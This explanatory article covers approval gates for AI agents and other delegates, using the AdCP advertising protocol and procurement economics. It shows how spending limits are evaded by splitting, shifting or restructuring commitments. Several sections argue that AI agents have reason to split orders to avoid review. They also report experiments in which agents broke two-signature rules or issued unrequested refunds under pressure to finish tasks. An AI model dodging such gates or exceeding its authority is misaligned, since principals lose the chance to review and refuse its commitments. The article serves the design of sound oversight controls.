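# Approval thresholds for AI agents and other delegates: money, quantity and scope limits, and how commitments are structured to stay below them

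## What authority limits and approval gates are

An authority limit sets what a delegate may commit a principal to without asking first. The principal is the party that has to honour the commitment, such as a company, a government department or a private person. The delegate acts for the principal and may be an employee, an official or, increasingly, an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as placing orders, without a person directing each step. A commitment is anything that binds the principal, including payments, contracts, renewals, guarantees and promises of exclusivity. An approval gate enforces the limit by holding any commitment that exceeds the delegate's authority until someone with more authority decides.

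Long before they had software agents, companies wrote delegation-of-authority policies that set a limit for each role and sent anything larger up the hierarchy. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how public procurement turned such limits into law. In the United States, a 1994 statute let officials make purchases below $2,500 without competitive quotes, and a rule published in August 2025 set the figure at $15,000. Universities apply the same idea to everyday spending. Stanford's *Financial Transaction Approval* requires someone with the appropriate financial authority to approve most transactions in the university's finance system before they count as complete, but it exempts some internal charges, such as bills for phones and computer support.

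A principal delegates decisions because reviewing each one takes time, the delegate often knows more about the purchase at hand, and some opportunities disappear while a request waits for approval. It keeps other decisions for itself because delegates make mistakes, their interests can differ from the principal's, and the principal may know things they do not, such as another department's plans for the same money.

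Approval is usually required only for large purchases because reviewing a small one can cost more than it saves. Suppose a review costs *c* in the reviewer's time, and a share *p* of purchases are mistakes that would waste the whole price *v* but that the reviewer would catch. A review then saves *p* × *v* on average, which exceeds its cost only if *v* is above *c*/*p*. If a review costs $50 and one purchase in a hundred is a mistake, the break-even price is $5,000. This calculation assumes that the price measures what the principal stands to lose, and that the price is settled before anyone compares it with the limit.

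### The parts of a gate

Advertising has a well-documented example of approval gates for AI agents. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard that defines a common set of requests agents send to publishers' systems to find advertising space, order it and track its delivery (AdCP, 2026). Six companies launched it on October 15, 2025, according to PPC Land's *PubMatic guardrails block AI agents from unapproved ad inventory*.

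Rijo relays an example from the protocol's documentation. An advertiser sets up a campaign plan with a $50,000 budget. Its buying agent may move up to $5,000 between sellers on its own and spend up to $20,000 in a single transaction. The agent then proposes to buy $25,000 of advertising on internet-connected televisions. The purchase fits within the plan but exceeds the transaction limit, so it goes to a person.

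Every gate has a measure (the quantity it checks), a threshold (the level at which it closes) and an escalation path. The measures in the AdCP example are the total spent under the plan, the amount moved between sellers and the price of one transaction. The advertiser chooses the threshold for each, which the documentation describes as "a human decision, not a technical default." Some firms set the threshold at zero. Fluency, which says it manages $3 billion a year in advertising spending, does not let language models execute anything and leaves spending to conventional software that follows the advertiser's rules.

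All three thresholds in the example are money limits, which restrict the amount per transaction or in total. A quantity limit restricts something countable other than money, such as units, orders, months or people affected. A scope limit restricts the kind of commitment by its purpose, counterparty, terms or reversibility.

The escalation path must specify who decides, how that person proves their identity, and what happens if they do not respond. The approver should be someone who has the authority to make the commitment themselves and does not report to the delegate. Proof of identity matters more when the delegate is software, because an agent with access to the approver's account could otherwise approve its own request. PubMatic, an advertising technology company and a founding member of AdCP, requires the approver to enter a one-time passcode. PPC Land notes that the passcode also lets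 an agency show a client later who authorised what.

Designers of approval gates most easily leave out a rule for when the approver doesn't reply. An unanswered request can wait, be refused after a time limit, pass to a deputy or be approved by default, though default approval only delays the action. IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, chose to make requests wait in its open-source buying agent, where by Rijo's account bookings stay on hold unless someone has switched on automatic approval, which is off by default. AdCP's format for a governance decision, *Interface CheckGovernanceResponse*, has an expiry time for approvals ("A lapsed approval is no approval") but no field for an approver who never replies, so whoever runs the gate has to supply that rule.

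### How a purchase passes through the checks

AdCP separates the agent that buys from the software that checks each proposed purchase against the campaign plan. The protocol calls this software a governance agent, and it acts for the advertiser. The order of the steps matters because each one blocks a way to bypass the next.

The advertiser first links its governance agent to its accounts with sellers, which gives the sellers credentials to run their own checks. It then registers the plan, including the total budget, the split between channels and the policies that apply. The advertiser names some of those policies. The governance agent can add others automatically by matching the plan's jurisdiction, industry or category, according to AdCP's published type definitions. Each change to the plan produces a new version number, and every check refers to one version, so an approval always applies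 to a known set of limits.

The buying agent searches for advertising space and finds the $25,000 television package. Before ordering, it sends the complete order to the governance agent, which can approve it, deny it, or approve it with conditions. The price is above $20,000, so a person must decide before the governance agent answers. In the worked example, the approver accepts the purchase on condition that delivery reports arrive weekly instead of at the end of the campaign. AdCP requires an agent that receives conditions to adjust its order and submit it for another check before it buys anything.

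Officials who buy advertising for the British government follow a similar process. Under Government Communications' *Advertising, marketing and communications spending control guidance*, each approved application gets a code, which the department must include in all briefs and paperwork for the case. A decision letter may add conditions, which the department must meet for its future applications to be accepted. AdCP's equivalent of the code is a signed token from the governance agent, which the buying agent attaches to its order.

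The seller checks the approval itself by calling the governance agent before it accepts the order, and it rejects the order if the governance agent denies it. A buying agent therefore cannot avoid the gate by going straight to the seller. After the purchase, the buying agent reports the outcome, and the governance agent deducts the $25,000 from the plan's remaining budget, leaving $25,000. The log records the approval, the approver's identity and the condition.

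In version 3.0 of AdCP, campaign governance was experimental, and sellers had to declare support for it before they could take part. If a seller had not done so, the gate operated only on the buyer's side. According to AdCP's *Build a Governance Agent*, a spending check compares a proposed purchase with the plan's total budget, a flag for compulsory human review and any custom policies. That list does not include a ceiling per transaction, such as the $20,000 limit, so an advertiser who wants one presumably has to write it as a custom policy or build it into the governance agent.

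The review flag is the protocol's main trigger that doesn't depend on money. In its library for the Go programming language, AdCP (2026) names four categories of policy that force human review of a plan: fair housing, fair lending, fair employment and pharmaceutical advertising. A $500 job advertisement therefore needs review just as a $50,000 one does. This makes sense when the possible harm is discrimination, because the people harmed are those who never see the advertisement, and its price is a poor guide to how many there are. AdCP bases the rule on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses.

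The flag switches on automatically whenever any policy attached to the plan calls for human review, and AdCP lets advertisers add restrictions to the shared policies but not relax them. According to Rijo, turning the flag off requires an override record with the approver's email address, an approval no more than 24 hours old and a written reason of at least 20 characters. The email address is a stronger safeguard than the length rule, because it gives a later investigator someone to ask, while a reason as thin as "client asked for this" is long enough to pass.

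### Gates, hard caps, alerts and audits

People use the word "limit" for several controls that treat the same $25,000 purchase very differently.

An approval gate pauses a purchase until a person decides whether to allow it, while a hard cap blocks it outright. AdCP's standard test scenarios include both for an agent that exceeds its spending authority. In one, a person reviews the purchase and approves it with conditions. In the other, AdCP specifies "No human escalation" and the purchase fails. A cap takes none of the reviewers' time and works even when no reviewer is available. But it also blocks large purchases that the principal would have welcomed, and the delegate can then only give up or change the order.

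An alert notifies someone of a purchase without blocking it. Under AdCP, an approval can carry a notice that, for example, the budget is approaching its limit. The governance agent can also raise a finding during the campaign if spending drifts from the plan by more than the threshold for moving money between sellers. An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can still act, such as by stopping the rest of the campaign.

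An audit takes place after the agent has acted, when the principal is usually already bound. But an auditor can look across hundreds of transactions and see a pattern that no check of a single purchase would reveal. IT Brief UK reports that PubMatic's system logs each action by an agent, with the time and whether a person approved it, and flags behaviour outside expected parameters for review.

The same threshold can serve as any of these. A governance agent under AdCP can run in audit, advisory or enforcement mode, and the mode determines whether its findings block a purchase. Organisations can use the audit and advisory modes to learn what their thresholds would block before enforcing them. A written policy with a $20,000 limit is therefore incomplete unless it also states what happens when a purchase exceeds that limit.

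### Why the measure is usually money

Most thresholds are amounts of money because the order already includes that figure, so a gate can check it without collecting new information. For example, a sample order in AdCP's developer guide includes a budget of $5,000, which the seller needs to process the order and the buyer needs for its accounts.

Money also provides a common measure for different kinds of purchases. A sample plan in the protocol's documentation divides $500,000 between online video, display advertising and audio. The governance agent can subtract the price of an audio ad or a web banner from the same total. A company can likewise set one monetary limit for a manager who buys both furniture and legal advice.

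Money limits are also easy to check, since two reviewers will not disagree about whether $25,000 is more than $20,000. Rules about the content of a purchase are harder to check. When a governance agent reports that an order may break a policy, AdCP's format lets it include a confidence score between 0 and 1 and an explanation of the doubt, for instance that the advertisement's target regions partly overlap the boundary of a jurisdiction.

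A delegate can make the same easy comparison before submitting anything. In AdCP, a refusal comes with an explanation, and the buying agent may correct its order and try again. In one of the protocol's test scenarios, a buyer shrinks a refused purchase until it fits within the plan's limits. If the buyer cuts a $25,000 advertising order to $20,000, the limit has worked and the advertiser has spent less. But on the figures in the worked example, two orders of $12,500 would also pass, because each is below the transaction limit and together they are well within the plan. A single lower-priced order with a longer commitment might also pass if the gate checks only the price.

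A delegate who writes purchase orders has some choice over the price, the number of orders and the terms. The break-even calculation left this out by taking the price as given. What does an authority limit still control when the delegate also chooses how to arrange the commitment?

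## Why a gate that measures only money can be avoided

A gate that checks only the price of each transaction limits the size of single orders but does much less to limit the delegate's total commitments. A commitment of almost any size can pass without anyone approving it if three conditions hold: the gate compares each transaction's price with a threshold separately, the delegate chooses which transactions to use to meet a need, and the delegate can easily divide a commitment or change its terms.

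Suppose a company's gate sends any purchase of $10,000 or more to a manager, and its purchasing agent needs 60 warehouse sensors at $800 each, or $48,000 in all. A single order for all 60 would go to the manager. If the agent instead placed five orders of 12 sensors, each order would cost $9,600 and none would go to the manager, though the company would buy the same sensors for the same total.

### Testing the premises

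A gate that checks transactions one at a time lacks the information to notice the five orders. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend at most $250 a day. The agent buys office supplies three times, for $90 each. Every purchase passes the $100 check, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A more careful reviewer, human or machine, would also miss this when looking at one order at a time, because no single order shows the total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI agents pay each other over blockchains, describes the same weakness in spending rules that apply to single transactions, because a series of valid payments can exceed what the user intended through repetition, fragmentation or timing.

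This part of the argument fails for a gate that also keeps a running total, as AdCP's does. A buyer who splits an order can get past the transaction limit but not past the plan's budget. The argument still applies to per-transaction thresholds and to everything below any total the principal also enforces.

Some goods, such as a $48,000 generator, cannot be bought in pieces, which also limits the delegate's freedom to choose the transactions. But even an indivisible purchase often comes with extras, such as installation, that the buyer can order separately. MRSC's *"Level Up" to Avoid Bid Splitting*, written for local governments in Washington State, describes a port with a $67,000 project, made up of $55,000 of equipment and $12,000 of installation. Projects of $40,000 or less qualify for the lightest form of competition, so the installation would qualify if the port treated it as a separate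 project. The delegate may also be able to rent the generator, which replaces one large payment with several smaller ones.

Buyers can split digital services into purchases of almost any size. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2026), which buys for the US federal government, announced an agreement with OpenAI that has no minimum order and no spending commitment. An agency pays only for what it uses, which helps it avoid overbuying but also lets it make each purchase as small as it likes.

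A gate that measures only money can miss spending above its threshold even when the delegate isn't trying to avoid review. The US Army's rules for purchase cards, in *Split Purchases*, give the example of a cardholder who orders $6,000 of goods for a customer on Monday. On Wednesday the same customer asks for another $5,000 from the same supplier. The Army does not count this as a split purchase, because the cardholder did not know about the second request when placing the first order. A $10,000 gate would still let the $11,000 through, just as it would if the cardholder had planned it. *Contract splitting* (2025), from the NHS Counter Fraud Authority, also warns that there may be good operational reasons for dividing work, and asks health bodies to record them. Motive does affect how often a delegate's combined spending exceeds the threshold and by how much. An innocent delegate exceeds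 it when requests happen to arrive that way, while one with a reason to avoid review can do it every time.

There are two stronger objections to the claim that dividing an order costs little. One is that small orders lose volume discounts. If the supplier would take 10% off a single order for 60 sensors, splitting it into five costs the company an extra $4,800. A big organisation can lose much more. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, as saying that "fragmented purchasing really limits the government's buying power". She credited unified agreements and less duplication with saving $1.6 billion.

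But the company pays the $4,800, and the delegate may not care. The loss would matter to a manager with a fixed budget, but not to an employee spending another department's money or an AI agent whose only instruction is to get the sensors installed by Friday. Lost discounts therefore deter splitting only when the delegate's goal includes keeping the price down. Otherwise, the principal pays more and does not get to review the purchase.

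Suppliers have little reason to refuse to split an order to keep it below a limit, because refusing could lose them the sale. UNC Charlotte's *Can I split a purchasing card transaction* bars staff from letting a merchant process one large sale over several transactions, days or cards. The university would have little need for this rule if merchants reliably refused. A supplier also sees only its own orders, so a delegate can buy 12 sensors from each of five suppliers without any of them knowing the total. Even a seller that checks approvals under AdCP asks about one order at a time.

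### When splitting pays

Suppose the whole need has value *V* and the gate triggers at a threshold *T*. Each piece must cost less than *T*, so the delegate needs at least *n* pieces, where *n* is the smallest whole number greater than *V*/*T*. For the sensors, *V*/*T* is 4.8, so *n* is 5. Goods that come in large units may need more pieces, because whole units can leave each order well below *T*.

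Let *c* be what each extra piece costs the delegate, and *G* what it costs the delegate to face the gate. Splitting pays when

(*n* − 1)*c* < *G*.

The left side has *n* − 1 because the delegate would have to place one order anyway. *G* is the cost of waiting for a decision plus the chance of refusal multiplied by the delegate's loss if refused. If waiting costs the delegate the equivalent of $300, and there is a one-in-ten chance of losing a purchase worth $2,000 to the delegate, *G* is $500. Buying the sensors in five orders then benefits the delegate as long as each of the four extra orders costs the delegate less than $125.

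The same inequality gives the largest commitment that a delegate has reason to split. With *G* at $500 and *c* at $50, splitting is worthwhile for up to ten pieces, so a delegate has reason to avoid the $10,000 gate for any commitment below $100,000. If *c* falls to five cents, splitting is worthwhile for up to 10,000 pieces, and the figure rises to $100 million. A company would be expected to notice 10,000 orders for sensors, but the calculation shows that much of the protection people credit to the threshold comes from the cost of placing an order, and disappears when orders become nearly free. *G* may also grow with *V*, since managers look harder at large requests, and this makes splitting more attractive for the commitments that the principal most wants to see.

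Galichon (2021) makes this argument formally for bank capital rules. Regulators have required banks to hold capital according to their value-at-risk, the smallest amount that would cover their losses in, say, 95% of cases. The paper, *The VaR at Risk*, supposes that a firm can divide its risk among any number of subsidiaries and that the rule applies to each separately. The firm splits its possible losses into bands that each have less than a 5% chance of occurring, and assigns each band to a different subsidiary. Every subsidiary then loses nothing in more than 95% of cases, so none needs capital, although the firm as a whole bears the same risk as before.

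Value-at-risk lacks subadditivity, the property that the requirement for a whole never exceeds the sum of the requirements for its parts. A money gate lacks it too, because one order for $48,000 needs a review while the five orders it is split into need none. Galichon suggests that the regulator could add a cost that rises with the number of subsidiaries, which would play the same role as (*n* − 1)*c*, but leaves the right size of that cost as an open problem. For purchases, a charge on every order would also fall on delegates who place many small orders for ordinary reasons.

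### Why an AI agent may have reason to split

For a human buyer, *c* is often substantial. MRSC notes that an agency that divides a project has to run several competitions, manage several contracts and coordinate the contractors itself, as a general contractor would. The buyer also has to sign five nearly identical orders that an auditor may later ask about.

An AI agent can place another order in seconds, with very little computing, by changing the date or delivery reference on an order it has already written and sending it to the supplier's system. It has no boredom or career risk to deter it, as a human buyer might. The principal usually pays any remaining costs, such as a delivery charge on each order. Unless someone designs the system otherwise, *c* for software is therefore close to zero, and even a small positive *G* makes splitting worthwhile.

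*G* is easy to understand for human delegates because formal procurement takes longer, as the NHS Counter Fraud Authority acknowledges. GSA explained its earlier low-priced AI deals by saying that agencies wanted to try new tools before "committing to a lengthy acquisition." Waiting does not bother an AI agent as it does a person. But if the agent is instructed to finish a task, a pending request leaves the task unfinished and a refusal may make it impossible. *G* is positive because the gate can keep the agent from the goal its principal gave it, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

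Experiments support this, although none of them tests splitting directly. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 openly available models tasks in simulated organisations that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, a payment needed two signatures but had only one, and the approvers were away, so the agent could either stop or go ahead without permission. When the rule appeared only in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. This rose to 43.6% when the researchers also told the agents to finish the task and had the software send them back to work whenever they stopped early. Another AI model classified a sample of the violations under this pressure and found that the agents gave the user's goal as their reason in 83% of them.

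The setting makes *G* unusually large, since no approval could arrive. But these agents broke a rule that they had almost always read, while an agent that splits an order under a bare per-transaction limit may break no written rule. Under pressure to finish, violation rates ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% of runs across models, so an agent's *G* depends on the model as well as the task. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction itself, the average violation rate under pressure was only 8.5%. A principal who does not want orders split should therefore say so in the agent's instructions and not rely on a policy manual, though 8.5% is still too high for the instruction to be the only safeguard.

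Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where the pressure came from performance targets. Agents broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, a similarly wide range.

The closest evidence of an agent adjusting a payment to fit a limit comes from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tests a system that restricts what customer-service agents can do. An operator asks for an immediate $1,200 refund for a customer, but the agent's limit is $500 per refund. The agent should refund nothing and escalate the request. In 9 of 60 runs, it issued a $500 refund that nobody had asked for. The same thing happened in 6 of 60 runs of a different set-up, in which the agent had a support role but the software did not enforce the limit. The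 agents seem to have done as much of the task as their authority allowed, and nothing suggests that they were hiding anything. The nine runs under the enforced limit produced nine refunds, so none of those agents paid the remaining $700 in further refunds, although the per-refund limit would have allowed it.

A principal can reduce *G* by answering requests quickly and approving sound ones readily. This removes the temptation to avoid the gate for purchases the principal would have approved anyway. It does little for purchases the principal would refuse, because the chance of refusal is part of *G* and the gate is there to stop those purchases. Preventing them from avoiding the gate requires a rule that changes what the gate measures.

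### Four ways to obtain 60 sensors

Splitting the order is only one option. The supplier might also offer a 60-month lease at $800 a month for the whole set, or a free trial that renews automatically and forbids the company to use any other supplier's sensors. The same $10,000 gate treats the four arrangements like this:

| Arrangement | Price the gate compares with $10,000 | Result | What the company has committed to |
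|---|---|---|---|
| One order for 60 sensors | $48,000 | A manager decides | $48,000 |
| Five orders for 12 sensors | $9,600 each time | All five pass | $48,000 |
| 60-month lease | $800 a month | Passes | $48,000 over five years |
| Free trial with automatic renewal and exclusivity | $0 | Passes | Renewal charges, with no other supplier allowed |

The five orders are an example of **splitting**, dividing one commitment into several that each fall below the threshold. The price on each order is correct, and the principal can find the true total by adding the prices, provided it can tell which orders belong together.

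**Shifting** means lowering the stated value of a single commitment until it falls below the threshold. Thirteen sensors cost $10,400, so a buyer might estimate the order at $9,900 and add the rest later. Colombian law makes this possible in public procurement by letting officials enlarge a contract by up to half its initial value after awarding it. Under such a rule, a contract awarded at $9,900 could grow to $14,850. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, find that 46.2% of the contracts Colombian buyers keep just below the threshold for an open tender end up above it.

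A price can fall without any shifting. If the buyer decides that 12 sensors are enough and never orders the thirteenth, the commitment has shrunk along with the price, and the gate has saved the company $800. A lower price counts as shifting only if the principal still owes as much as before.

A value can also rise unintentionally after the gate has checked it. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application that shows $210,000 of past losses and passes a check that refers anything above $250,000 to a manager. A later document adds a valid claim of $75,000, bringing the losses to $285,000, and the insurer issues a quote without any manager having seen the account. They propose repeating the comparison on the final figure just before the commitment takes effect. This also catches an understated price if the true price comes out before signing, but an addition made after signing needs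 its own check.

**Restructuring** means moving part of a principal's commitment into terms that the gate does not measure. The lease does this through its duration. Its monthly price of $800 is accurate, and a search for related orders finds nothing because there is only one contract. A full year of payments comes to $9,600, which is still below the threshold. The Army's rules treat a monthly service as too large for a purchase card when its known yearly total exceeds the limit, but this lease would pass that test too if the limit were $10,000. A running total of actual payments would trigger the gate in the thirteenth month, when the company already owes the remainder. To catch the lease in time, the gate has to multiply the monthly price by the number of months during which the company cannot cancel.

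Long before AI agents, companies restructured leases in this way to stay on the right side of accounting rules. Depending on its terms, a lease either went onto a company's balance sheet as a liability or stayed off it. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2005) reported that leases clustered at terms close to the dividing lines without crossing them. The staff estimated that about $1.25 trillion in non-cancellable future lease payments appeared only in the notes to companies' accounts, according to a summary on Mondaq. That total includes everything the rule left off balance sheets, including leases signed for ordinary business reasons, so it doesn't show how much companies deliberately kept off.

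Even multiplying the price by the term doesn't show what the free trial will cost, because the price is $0. The cost depends on whether anyone remembers to cancel, what the supplier charges on renewal, and how much the company would have saved by buying elsewhere. If the trial renews at $800 a month and runs for five years, the company pays $48,000. The promise to use no other supplier has no price on the form, but it weakens the company's position in every later negotiation.

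The US government's recent AI purchases show that the price at signing can be far below the eventual cost. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT for federal agencies at $1 per agency. FedScoop reports that this and similar deals, some as low as $0.47, had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people by May 2026. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert quoted by FedScoop, argued that "lifecycle costs, operational dependency, and reduced negotiating leverage" would come later, and that staff would find it painful to give up tools they had built their work around. GSA negotiated these deals openly, and nobody was avoiding a gate. OpenAI's subscriptions also did not renew automatically, so agencies had a chance to reconsider. But a gate that measures only money would have counted the ChatGPT deal as $1, and an agent that accepted a similar offer for a company would have passed it.

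### Cheap acts with large consequences

In all of these cases, the delegate or the supplier has some choice about how the commitment appears at the gate. A gate that measures only money can also fail when nobody has arranged anything, because the price can be a poor measure of what is at stake.

Suppose an AI agent emails an announcement to 100,000 customers. AWS's *Amazon SES pricing* lists $0.16 per 1,000 emails on the entry plan, so the mailing costs about $16. If the announcement contains a wrong price or discloses private information, the harm could far exceed $10,000. A gate that measures only money counts the $16 and not the possible harm, even though the agent has not split the mailing, understated its cost or hidden anything in its terms.

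The $500 job advertisement that AdCP sends for human review is another example of a blind spot. Blind spots need a different remedy than structuring does. Adding up the agent's spending gives the true total of $16, and checking the contract's duration doesn't help because there is effectively no contract. Lowering the threshold hardly helps either, because a limit low enough to stop a $16 mailing would send almost every purchase the agent makes to a manager. The existing $10,000 limit would allow more than 60 million emails at the listed rate. The principal has to count the emails or restrict what the agent may send.

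A gate that measures something other than money can catch actions that a money limit misses, but this change does not by itself prevent splitting. For example, an agent limited to 10,000 emails per mailing can stay within the limit by sending ten separate mailings.

### What a fixed cap permits as prices fall

A money gate can also loosen when prices fall, even if the threshold and the delegate's behaviour stay the same. At a unit price of *p*, a single transaction below the threshold *T* can contain just under *T*/*p* units, so halving the price roughly doubles the quantity that can be bought without approval.

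This happens quickly with AI services, which typically charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. After three years at those rates, a fixed monthly cap on an agent's AI spending would permit about 6.6 times as many tokens from the cheapest class and 3.8 times as many from the mid-priced one. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell faster in older data, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, but cautioned that the fastest declines might not last.

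Lower unit prices do not always lower bills, because people use the savings to attempt larger jobs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites reports that running a single leading benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. An agent that uses many more tokens on each task may still reach its cap as often as before. The cap still limits the bill, but the agent can take more actions before reaching it.

If the price of the sensors drops from $800 to $160 each, all 60 cost $9,600 and fit into a single order below the threshold, without anyone splitting the purchase. This matters little if the manager was concerned about the $48,000, because the company now spends only a fifth of that. But if the manager was concerned about connecting 60 new devices to the company's network, the manager has lost the chance to review them.

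## What people do near money thresholds

Many governments publish the value of each contract they sign, so economists can check whether officials arrange purchases to stay below a limit. Most of this research concerns thresholds in procurement law, above which officials must follow a slower or more open procedure. Crossing one of these thresholds usually means more paperwork and more bidders, rather than a decision by someone who may refuse, as at an approval gate. In both cases, the delegate has some control over the value that is compared with the limit.

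Two Spanish purchases illustrate shifting and splitting. Spain lets public bodies award small contracts directly to a supplier, and in March 2018 it lowered the limit for goods and services from €18,000 to €15,000. The national heritage agency had been paying a firm €17,999.99 a year to operate the fountains at La Granja de San Ildefonso. Civio (2020), a Spanish non-profit that investigates public spending, found that the price of the same contract fell to €14,900 in April 2019. An air base in Zaragoza spent €49,000 on a kitchen through six contracts with one company, each below €15,000. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Divide and conquer*, there was one contract each for two ovens, a fridge, the cupboards, a dishwasher, a table and a water heater.

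The fountain contract is an awkward case of shifting, because the agency now pays less for the same service. Economists still count it because they can see from their records that a contract's value fell below a threshold, but can rarely tell whether the buyer's real obligation shrank too.

### How economists measure bunching

If no rule changed at $100,000, there would be nearly as many contracts worth $101,000 as $99,000. Bunching is an excess of contracts just below a threshold and a shortage just above it, compared with what one would expect without the threshold. To measure it, a researcher sorts contracts into narrow bands by value and compares the actual number in each band, *n*, with the expected number, *e*:

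excess = sum of (*n* − *e*) over the bands just below the threshold

gap = sum of (*e* − *n*) over the bands just above it

If officials only shift contracts from above the threshold to below it, the excess below equals the gap above. If they split contracts, the excess is larger than the gap, because one big contract becomes several small ones. If they abandon some purchases because the full procedure is too much trouble, the gap is larger than the excess.

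Both the excess and the gap arise because the cost of the procedure jumps at the threshold, a jump economists call a notch. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) estimates that the full US federal procedure costs the official and the supplier a combined average of $12,800 per contract. With a threshold at $100,000, they can avoid that cost on a $101,000 contract by taking $1,000 off the price. On a $150,000 contract, they would have to give up $50,000, a third of the purchase. The contracts that pile up below the threshold therefore come mostly from a narrow range just above it, which empties as a result. If the cost rose gradually with contract value, nobody would gain much by leaving any particular range.

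Officials have little reason to keep a contract below a threshold when crossing it adds little burden. Since 2001, US federal officials have had to advertise contracts above $25,000 on a government website, but the rule allows exemptions. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2022) found little evidence that defence officials kept contracts below that figure to avoid advertising them.

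The expected number of contracts is the hardest part to estimate. Officials like round numbers, and US contract values cluster at multiples of $5,000 and $10,000, so there would be some spike at $100,000 even without a rule. One common solution is to fit a smooth curve to the values far from the threshold and use it to estimate how many contracts to expect nearby.

Carril had stronger evidence because the threshold changed during the period studied. US officials can buy through a simplified procedure, using informal quotations, up to a limit that rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year. Above the limit, they usually have to write an evaluation plan, score the proposals and negotiate with the best-rated bidders. Carril examined stand-alone federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, excluding research and development. Contracts clustered just below $100,000 before the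 change and just below $150,000 afterwards. In 2011 there were spikes at both values, perhaps because officials had settled some contracts before the change or had not yet noticed it.

To estimate what would have happened under the old limit, Carril compared the number of contracts in each size band before and after the limit rose. Carril then used the changes below $50,000 and above $300,000, where the threshold should have had no influence, to predict the changes in between. The same method found almost no effect in years when the threshold didn't change. Under the higher limit, officials signed about 4,100 more contracts a year than predicted, and spent over $500 million more. About two-thirds of the increase above $100,000 came from purchases that officials would otherwise have abandoned, so the old threshold had prevented some contracts as well as making others smaller.

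Carril also tested whether the bunching came from officials splitting purchases. Federal rules forbid them to do this to qualify for the simplified procedure, but they may not obey. Contracts bunched just as much when an office dealt with a supplier only once in a year, and so could not have split an order with that supplier. They also bunched just as much when an office bought a type of product only once. Both tests would miss a buyer who split a purchase across different suppliers and product codes, as the Zaragoza air base might have done with its ovens and cupboards. But the number of contracts rose when the threshold was raised, and it should have fallen if splitting explained all the bunching, because officials would have needed fewer pieces.

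### Shifting and splitting in Colombia

In Colombia, officials have to hold an auction even for small purchases, so staying below a threshold gets them a simpler auction rather than the freedom to pick a supplier. In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) studied about 120,000 contracts that national public bodies put out to tender between 2018 and March 2024. For the smallest purchases, anyone can bid and the lowest price wins. For medium-sized ones, companies register their interest, the buyer draws ten at random if more than ten register, and bids are scored on quality as well as price. The largest purchases go to a fully open auction with scoring. The three procedures take about two, four and nine weeks.

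The buyer estimates the value of each purchase. That estimate determines which auction applies but does not cap the final price. In the simplest auction, 13% of contracts cost more than the estimate, as did 30% in the middle one.

The thresholds depend on the buyer's annual budget, and for each group of buyers the upper threshold is ten times the lower one. In 2019, a public body with a budget just under $30.84 million could use the simplest auction only up to $7,112, while one just over that budget could use it up to $11,430. If bodies with nearly the same budget differ sharply in how many contracts they have around $7,112, the threshold is a likely reason. Ivars and Olave Cruz compared bodies on either side of each budget line that separates Colombia's five categories of buyer, and pooled the results.

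At the lower threshold, the study found 931 extra contracts just below the limit, equal to 60% of the comparison group's contracts in the range examined, and 889 missing above it (57%). At the upper threshold, it found only 87 extra contracts (27%) and 154 missing (48%). Officials seem to have moved contracts from above the lower threshold to below it, while at the upper threshold more contracts were missing above the limit than were added below it.

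To separate splitting from shifting, Ivars and Olave Cruz wrote a rule for recognising the pieces of a split purchase. It flags contracts from the same buyer if they:

- are of the same type (goods, services or works);
- fall within a seven-day window;
- have durations that differ by less than seven days;
- have estimated values within 30% of each other.

They treated every contract the rule did not flag as a possible case of shifting. Their results divide like this:

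| Threshold | Contracts | Excess below | Gap above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Not flagged (shifting) | 807 | 807 |
| Lower | Flagged (splitting) | 124 | 82 |
| Upper | Not flagged (shifting) | 48 | 114 |
| Upper | Flagged (splitting) | −19 | 40 |

The data at the lower threshold fit the theory well. Among unflagged contracts, the number of extra contracts below the threshold equals the number missing above it, as it would if officials only shifted contracts from above to below. Among flagged contracts, there are about three extra below the threshold for every two missing above it. Detected splitting accounts for only 13% of the total excess, although the other 87% must include some undetected splits.

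Ivars and Olave Cruz conclude that splitting becomes the main method at the upper threshold, but the evidence for this is weak. Their rule finds more shifting than splitting there too. The negative figure means that the comparison group had more flagged contracts below the threshold than the group that faced it, so the comparison is unreliable. The excesses in the table add up to 29, but they should add up to the 87 in the overall estimate. Because the gap exceeds the excess even among unflagged contracts, the researchers infer that their rule missed many splits. Abandoned purchases would produce the same pattern, an explanation the researchers offer elsewhere in the paper.

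Two other details complicate the lower-threshold result. The buyers with the largest budgets have no comparison group above them, so Ivars and Olave Cruz estimated their expected contracts from other buyers' behaviour. They found about 4,760 extra contracts and about 2,900 missing ones. The larger number of extra contracts suggests splitting, unless the estimate of expected contracts was too low. The main comparison group also differs from the lower-limit group more than the design assumes. Environmental bodies make up 24% of the lower-limit group and 2% of the comparison group, while labour and transport bodies make up 2% of the lower-limit group and 35% of the comparison group.

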